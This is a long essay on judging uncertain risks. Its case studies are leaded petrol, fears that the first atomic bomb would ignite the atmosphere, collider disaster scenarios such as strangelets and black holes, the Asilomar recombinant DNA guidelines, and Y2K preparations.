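Lead began to leave American petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which car makers were about to fit to reduce smog. The EPA therefore required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974. To protect health, it also ordered cuts in the lead content of other petrol. Ethyl sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the cuts in 1976. The decision ended Kehoe's rule for American petrol by allowing the EPA to act on a significant risk without first proving that the fuel had hurt people.

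The EPA cut the limit to a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon in 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. The European Union did so in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

National surveys showed how much of the lead in people's blood had come from petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead in the United States fell by 37%, closely following the fall in the amount of lead refiners used in petrol. The average dropped from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 2.8 in 1988–91. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in most tins during this period, so the reduction of lead in petrol does not account for the whole decline.

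In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that Americans born since 1940 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or about 2.6 for each American alive in 2015. They took blood lead levels from the national surveys and inferred those for earlier years, back to 1940, from the amount of lead in petrol. They then applied published estimates of the IQ lost at each level. The figures for the early decades are the least certain. The total also includes the effects of lead from paint, pipes and tins, so the loss from petrol alone must be smaller.

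### What an official could have known in 1925

The warning about exhaust was correct, and it counts as a missed warning because the government took about fifty years to act on it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes leaded petrol among its widely accepted tragedies and also examines some 80 cases of alleged over-regulation.

Lead was already known at the time of the conference to be a poison that accumulated in the body, and nearly everyone would breathe it if the fuel succeeded. Edsall explained that for every worker with clear lead poisoning there were many more with vague ill health, so doctors could expect to diagnose few cases whether or not exhaust was dangerous. There were also other ways to stop engine knock. Howard himself mentioned that in 1923 about 70% of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore was a blend with benzol, a liquid made from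 coal, and Kettering knew that alcohol worked too. Kovarik concludes that industry executives were not telling the truth when they claimed to have no alternative.

An official who allowed the fuel in 1926 could have given good reasons. No one had found anyone poisoned by exhaust, though a blind study with comparison groups had just looked for such people. Benzol was also a cumulative poison. Many people feared that oil would run out, and a Navy officer told the conference that leaded fuel was the only satisfactory one for its aircraft. Lead from exhaust might also have seemed a minor addition to the lead in paint. The Surgeon General had no legal power to ban the fuel. Even Edsall, who had told the conference that there was clearly a hazard, signed the committee's report.

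The decision to let sales resume was therefore defensible as a temporary one. The failure to continue the study is much harder to defend, because continuing it would have cost very little compared with banning the fuel. Under the rule from the first section, C was tiny and L was potentially enormous, so even a small chance that Henderson was right would have justified paying for the study. The Public Health Service did propose regular medical tests, but only for people who made the additive or mixed it into petrol, not for those who would merely breathe the exhaust. For the mixers, it asked the distributor to choose a group of at least 40 men.

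## Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere or a collider destroy the Earth?

An official unsure about leaded petrol could have allowed sales and paid for a study of the results. Nobody can test a threat to the whole world this way, because a trial that went wrong would leave no one to learn from it. Physicists have had to judge two such threats mainly by calculation. In the 1940s they asked whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, and in 1999 and 2008 they answered fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

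### Teller's question

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. The bomb would use fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was also interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join at very high temperatures and release energy. He asked whether the heat of a fission bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air fuse. If it could, the heat from that fusion might ignite the air further out, and so on around the world.

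In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled that the possibility of igniting the atmosphere alarmed Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become the laboratory's director. Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would react. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports Compton's later recollection that he and Oppenheimer believed experiments were needed to make sure. Nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until after the war.

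Teller's worry was well founded, because he had described a physical mechanism that depended on an unknown number. By the time of the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Bethe was certain the air would not burn. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would. But James Conant, a chemist who helped run the bomb project, wrote that the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

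### Why the air would not burn

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained the physics in a secret report of August 1946. Konopinski had worked on the problem at Los Alamos before the Trinity test, but it is not clear how closely his earlier calculations matched the later report. They described a chain of events in the heated air:

1. Nitrogen nuclei collide. They are positively charged and repel each other, so only fast ones get close enough to fuse.
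2. Each fusion releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), mostly as the motion of the fragments. The fragments hit other nuclei and heat them.
3. The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons.
4. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.

The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. Konopinski and his colleagues did not know how often colliding nuclei would fuse, so they deliberately guessed high. In their most pessimistic calculation, they ignored the repulsion between nuclei and assumed that nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

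They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It shrank as the air became hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke write that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. Reaching the dangerous range would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, X-rays leaving such a large ball of hot air would hit electrons and carry off more of the electrons' energy, which would cool the air further.

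Despite this, the report ended by saying that some more complicated form of burning might still be possible. It recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere by using a new accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the measurements were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains. It would also require a 20-million-megaton bomb, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest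 ever exploded.

### The "three in a million" story

Three in a million was supposedly the highest chance of destroying the world that Compton would accept, though a popular version of the story gives it as the chance the physicists calculated before going ahead. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Compton. In the passage, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chances were "more than approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. This is Buck's summary, not a direct quotation from Compton.

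In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". A note added to Bethe's interview gives the figure as one in three million instead, which is nine times smaller.

Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's remarks match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton may still have mentioned the number. Teller said in a recording for Web of Stories that later research had improved the physicists' "assurance of one in a million" to one in many trillions. The physicists may have used such figures loosely, but the 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and does not calculate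 a probability of disaster.

### Strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" of producing particles called strangelets. He added that a disaster was "not plausible", but the press took up the question of whether one could happen. The laboratory asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review.

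Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained strange quarks. Some theorists have suggested that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positive, and turn them into more strange matter. It would keep growing this way until it had converted the whole Earth.

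Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four things that would all have to be true:

- Large lumps of strange matter are stable.
- Lumps small enough for a collider to make last long enough to do harm.
- The most stable strangelets are negatively charged. A positive one would repel nuclei and do nothing.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce them.

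They thought each of these was unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to believe the last two. They also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years.

The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei from space strike iron nuclei in its surface, about 60 billion times a second at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Reaching RHIC's collision energy takes a cosmic ray with 2,000 times as much energy, and the review's formula for cosmic rays implies that collisions this powerful are about 400,000 times rarer. At that rate, the Moon would need about 16 days to match the 200 billion or so collisions that RHIC's planners expected in ten years. The Moon has existed for about 5 billion years without turning into strange matter.

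This argument has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving very fast, and a strangelet might break up before it slowed down. In a collider, two beams meeting head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would eventually drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare or absent. The three physicists concluded that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

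This second argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do damage on Earth. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such loopholes and noted that the Brookhaven reviewers had "shift[ed] their ground considerably" between versions of their report. The later version accepted that no limit based on cosmic rays would rule out strangelets with certain unlucky properties. But Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a loophole does not make dangerous strangelets more likely. They were still confident mainly because the physics made all four conditions improbable, which Kent did not dispute.

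### Black holes

Fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, were mostly about black holes. Gravity is normally far too weak for a collider to make one, but in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could become strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to produce tiny black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, a process that follows from several theories but nobody has observed. Critics asked what would happen if one did not evaporate.

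Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that any black holes the LHC made would be stable. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth would then make them too, but the Earth's survival would not prove them harmless. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light. If it were electrically charged, the surrounding matter would slow it and could stop it inside the Earth. If it were neutral, it would probably fly straight through, whereas some of the LHC's black holes would be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

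White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. A white dwarf packs about the Sun's mass into a ball roughly the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still. Giddings and Mangano calculated that any black hole able to destroy the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would destroy a white dwarf much faster. Some known white dwarfs have lasted for billions of years, so such black holes cannot be forming inside them.

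A more powerful collider needs a new safety calculation. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the calculation for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They estimated how many black holes the Earth would trap and how such black holes, if they exist, would affect dense stars.

### When the safety argument is wrong

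According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of the chance of a black hole disaster as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take so small a number at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and physicists sometimes make mistakes. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

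P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total.

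A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The strangelet calculation by Dar and his colleagues had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

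### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test showed that experts could get a calculation badly wrong even when lives depended on it. The United States exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. It released 15 megatons, while the highest prediction was 6 megatons according to Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013). Ord and colleagues give a predicted range of 4 to 8. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

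The unexpected yield was only part of the mistake. The planners had exploded a large bomb on a coral reef in 1952 that produced a great deal of fallout, but many of them believed it had produced little. The wind had carried the fallout over the open sea, and the monitoring seems to have been confined to islands.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), physicists at Los Alamos, found in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the usual explanation for the extra yield is false. According to that explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, the designers overlooked the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Many experts believed this for decades, and internal Los Alamos documents repeated it. When Bates and Chadwick ran the laboratory's modern computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar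 results with different codes. They suspect that the designers had poor data on how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme conditions, but the true cause may never be known.

An error of this size in the fusion rate could have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 in the report on igniting the atmosphere. But Konopinski and his colleagues had already exaggerated that rate, and the factor was that low only at a temperature far higher than any bomb's. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they had no such allowance for error. A safety argument is much more reliable when it assumes the worst about quantities nobody has measured.

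### The guess inside the formula

The least certain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be. The table shows how heavily the total chance of disaster depends on it, using the same report and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
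|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 billion |

A technology can be safe even if an argument for its safety is flawed. If someone found a mistake in the white dwarf calculation, there would still be good theoretical reasons to expect black holes to evaporate, and the LHC might be unable to make them at all. One in a thousand therefore seems much too high here. It would be more reasonable for a machine whose designers had only one argument for its safety and no idea what would happen if that argument was wrong.

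Ord and colleagues also calculate how low P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. The Earth had about 6.5 billion people at the time, so a one in a million chance of destroying it amounts to 6,500 expected deaths, even before counting future generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, then P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. Most physicists would probably regard 0.15% as absurdly high, but explaining why would require a further safety argument.

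Independent arguments are worth demanding because if one is flawed, another may still hold. If three arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, although arguments by the same two people are unlikely to be fully independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a separate team try to show that the experiment is dangerous.

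Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. The strangelet and black hole scenarios deserved a calculation because they had mechanisms, however improbable.

### Why survival is weak evidence

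Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that the Earth's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays, which many people find reassuring, is biased evidence of safety. Suppose natural catastrophes destroy 999 of every 1,000 planets before intelligent life can evolve. The inhabitants of the remaining planet will see that it has always survived, just as they would if such catastrophes never happened. The same bias affects the argument that AI cannot destroy humanity because no earlier technology has.

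Our past survival is least reliable as evidence of safety for a third collider scenario, vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might start a change that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. The RHIC reviewers calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened close enough to have affected us. They concluded that RHIC's chance of causing vacuum decay was at most 2 in 10³⁶, but we could not have observed any other outcome, because vacuum decay from any of those collisions would have destroyed us.

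To get round this, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Many similar planets are much older. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached their part of the universe. If vacuum decay struck a region once every billion years on average, for example, the region's chance of lasting an extra 5 billion years would be e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150, so observers on late planets like ours would be rare. From the estimated ages of planets, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once every billion years. Cosmic rays cause far more collisions than accelerators do, so they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

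*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the date of Earth's formation is not evidence of how often catastrophes destroy planets one at a time. If a strangelet is equally likely to destroy any planet in any given year, a planet that forms late has the same chance as an early one of lasting the 4.5 billion years that intelligent life took to appear here. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only for catastrophes that would also stop later planets from forming, which include vacuum decay but not strangelets or small black holes.

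For those dangers, we can learn more from objects whose destruction we would have survived. People could exist whether or not black holes were destroying distant white dwarfs, so the great age of those stars is much better evidence of safety than the age of the Earth. Similarly, the measurements at Oak Ridge are better evidence than the Trinity test, because they could have revealed a danger, whereas no one would have been left to remember the test if it had ignited the atmosphere.

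## Precautions followed by no disaster in recombinant DNA and Y2K

The colliders ran without special precautions, so precautions can't explain why no disaster followed. They might explain it for genetic engineering in the 1970s and for Y2K, a fault in the way computers stored dates. In both cases people acted on a warning, and they may have averted a real harm or responded to a false alarm. Biologists settled much of the question by exposing mice to what they feared. For Y2K, most of the evidence comes from comparing countries and firms that prepared thoroughly with others that did little.

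### The fear of escaped genes

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They cut out a gene and attach it to a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the new gene every time it divides, and it may also make the protein the gene encodes.

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous. Other biologists, led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, therefore asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped (*The DNA Dilemma*, Invention & Technology), and Berg put the experiment off.

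Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, had planned the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first, smaller safety conference in 1973 to her plan. Another student, John Morrow, then helped Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer copy frog genes in bacteria. Their success made the technique much more attractive and the safety question more urgent.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxin genes, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. They admitted that they were judging a potential danger, because there were few experimental data. But their concern was well founded, because laboratory workers still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and could swallow what they were studying, *E. coli*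 can live in people, and bacteria can pass DNA to one another.

The scientists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were doing the experiments themselves. Scientists who ask for a pause in their own work have little to gain from exaggerating the danger, which is less obviously true of AI developers who warn about products they sell. The biologists' willingness to pause their work showed that they were sincere, but they could still have been wrong about how dangerous the bacteria were.

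### Asilomar

The pause lasted until a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 24–27 February 1975. The organisers invited mainly scientists who were using the technique or considering it, along with experts on its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 21 were from the news media. According to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to resume if each experiment had adequate containment.

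The final statement, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the containment to the estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
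| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a very dangerous microbe resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

For the time being, scientists were not to do certain experiments at all, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

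Berg and his co-authors relied most on biological barriers: bacteria unable to survive in nature, and vectors that could grow only in those bacteria. A bacterium that needs a rare nutrient will die without it even if a worker forgets to wear gloves. They insisted that researchers test these weakened strains before relying on them.

They also designed the precautions so that they could be relaxed later. Protection was to be "greater at the beginning" and to change as knowledge improved, and they accepted that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. They listed open questions, including whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside and whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect an animal, and gave research on them high priority. The government carried out this research, unlike the further research that the committee on leaded petrol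 had asked for in 1926.

### Feeding the bacteria to mice

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. Researchers funded by the NIH had to follow them, and many private companies did so voluntarily. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three grades of weakened bacteria and vectors.

In 1975 British researchers reported that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, died out within days when volunteers swallowed it. K-12 had lived in laboratories for half a century and no longer competed well in the gut. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. A microbe needs many traits working together to spread through a population, and K-12 lacked most of them.

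Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH published the most direct test in 1979. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours, into weakened *E. coli*. They then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected others with them. When the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA, no mouse became infected. When the researchers took the DNA out of the bacteria and cut the viral part free, it did infect mice, so the genes could still do harm. Some preparations with two copies joined end to end were infectious, but much less so than the virus itself.

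The freed DNA did infect mice, so the researchers knew that they would have noticed an infection. The Ohio surveys of leaded petrol had lacked that assurance. The mouse experiment was limited to one virus in one animal, but the researchers had picked a case in which the feared infection should have been easy to produce, and putting the virus into bacteria made it *less* dangerous than it was in nature.

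The NIH made its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978 and for some time afterwards revised them about every three months. By the early 1980s most experiments with K-12 needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Loosening the rules produced more evidence about the danger, because if containment alone had been preventing an epidemic, people should have started to fall ill as it weakened. Thousands of laboratories took up the technique, but nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of experiment that Berg postponed.

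Some of the people who raised the alarm later decided it was overstated. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but soon campaigned against the guidelines as a waste of time and money. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had built one of the weakened strains, told the NIH in 1977 that he no longer saw any danger in putting foreign DNA into K-12.

The warning about ordinary experiments with K-12 was a false alarm, but a well-founded one. The evidence does not cover the experiments that the Asilomar conference deferred. Nobody has shown that it is safe to copy the genes of any toxin or dangerous microbe without special care, and laboratories still restrict such work.

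### Asilomar after fifty years

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The evidence about K-12 had been available for decades, so scholars writing for the anniversary focused largely on who should control a new technology. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the original meeting gave scientists a way to regulate themselves, and that this mattered more than its specific rules. Researchers who wanted to use the technique had most of the votes on how to restrict it, which supports this reading.

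Scientists governed themselves only briefly. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. If Scheffler is right, these precautions did less harm than Watson feared, at least to companies that needed to know what a city would allow.

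The restraint was also international. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in both Western Europe and the United States. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force a month after the meeting. The mouse experiments were evidence only about accidents, not about what a government might do with the technique on purpose.

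### The two-digit year

Early computers had little storage, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104. Her age should have been

1992 − 1888 = 104,

but a computer that stored only the last two digits would have calculated

92 − 88 = 4.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) tells her story along with other early failures. The error was rare in 1992 because few people alive had been born before 1900, but in 2000 it would affect nearly everyone. For someone born in 1962, the program would calculate 0 − 62 and get an age of minus 62. Programs that checked expiry dates, calculated interest or sorted records by date could go wrong in the same way.

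Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. A cheaper repair, called windowing, made the program read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Many organisations replaced old systems altogether.

Some people expected not only wrong bills but failures that might spread, because digital controllers ran lifts, factories and power stations, and many of them could fail at midnight. Engineers could test one machine at a time by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the reactor shut down. The date fault was therefore real, and repairing it prevented some failures. But engineers could not test whether failures would spread across a country, because they could not set all its clocks forward.

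### What people spent and what still failed

John Koskinen, who coordinated the American Y2K preparations, put the cost at $100 billion in the United States and another $100 billion elsewhere, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). Other estimates of the world total go up to $500 billion. Organisations had no agreed way of counting the cost, and some of the money bought new computers that they would have needed soon anyway.

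Thomas lists dozens of failures that still happened on or after 1 January 2000. Some were comic, as when a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, the charge at $2.50 a day for a film 100 years late. Others were more serious. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process data from its intelligence satellites for two and a half hours.

The worst documented harm from Y2K happened in Sheffield, England. The Northern General Hospital used a computer to estimate each pregnant woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. From 4 January to 24 May 2000, the computer miscalculated the women's ages. About 150 high-risk women, out of some 4,000 screened at nine hospitals, were told they were at low risk, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. They therefore lost the chance to decide on further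 tests in good time. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions.

Staff had noticed odd results but thought the mix of women using the service had changed. The inquiry blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well until then. According to The Independent, a routine audit revealed the error, but according to Thomas, it came to light because a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The Sheffield error was a missed warning, since almost everyone who ran a computer must have heard about Y2K by 2000.

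The Sheffield error also shows that the first verdicts on Y2K could not be trusted to be complete. In February 2000, while the computer in Sheffield was still giving women wrong results, the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that no failure had caused serious disruption. But the committee suspected that many failures would never become public, and it noted that 32 countries, including Britain, had officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had described some.

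### Countries that prepared little

Before the date change, the economist John Quiggin argued in the Australian press that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet these countries had no more serious trouble than the United States or Australia, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

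Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited for systems to fail and then repaired them, an approach called "fix on failure". He makes an exception for the few systems that must never stop. He thinks managers overspent because one who skipped the repairs and was unlucky could lose a lawsuit, while one who wasted money could always say that the repairs had worked. Quiggin compares the episode to a moral panic but notes that it had no folk devil, since few people blamed the programmers.

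Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in advance. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, and because no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. This estimate is too confident, because a year without critical failures does not rule them out in the next, and the systems that process future dates, such as accounting systems, are not the ones that run a power station when the date changes.

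The argument also came too late to prevent most of the spending. International Data Corporation, a market research firm, estimated that Americans spent $134 billion on Y2K, $34 billion of it in 1999, the year Quiggin's evidence appeared. If that is right, about three-quarters of the spending fell outside that year.

Defenders of the repairs gave three main replies to the comparison with Italy. One was that late starters benefited from work that others had already paid for. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but eventually only a few cents, because programmers had built good automatic tools. Early testers had also learned which kinds of equipment were safe to ignore, and software suppliers had corrected products sold worldwide.

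Another reply is that the laggards did more than outsiders realised. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations abroad simply set their clocks back, and others had extra staff ready to run systems by hand.

According to USINFO (2000), Koskinen also argued that less prepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin finds this plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy. He adds that if old software was the problem, countries with older computers should have suffered most. He also asks why Australia did not borrow other countries' work if late starters could.

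Australia probably could have waited longer, but not every country could have, because someone had to build the tools and discover that most equipment was safe. The Cooperation Center says that the countries that started early were those that depended most on computers and faced the most risk by waiting.

The Cooperation Center also tried to show that spending differed less than it seemed. It divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how many computers it had, and got about $195 for the United States and $97 for Italy. But the United States started early and Italy started late, so spending in 1999 alone is a poor basis for comparison. Total American spending of $134 billion comes to about $780 for each of the country's 172 million lines, so if Italy spent little before 1999, the real gap was closer to eight to one. Even that ratio doesn't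 measure how much less work the Italians did, because the price of the work had fallen so far. Bulgaria is harder for defenders of the spending to explain, since it spent only $2 per line that year and had no disaster either.

### Which systems were worth checking

Much of this dispute disappears if we consider one kind of system at a time. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those would have gone wrong. With a fault rate of 3 in 832, the rule from the first section implies that checking a controller was worthwhile if a failure would cost more than about 280 times as much as the check. A controller that cooked food could meet that standard, because Kraft would have had to destroy any food it might have undercooked. Quiggin recalls advice to check office microwaves too, although their failure would not have cost enough to justify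 it.

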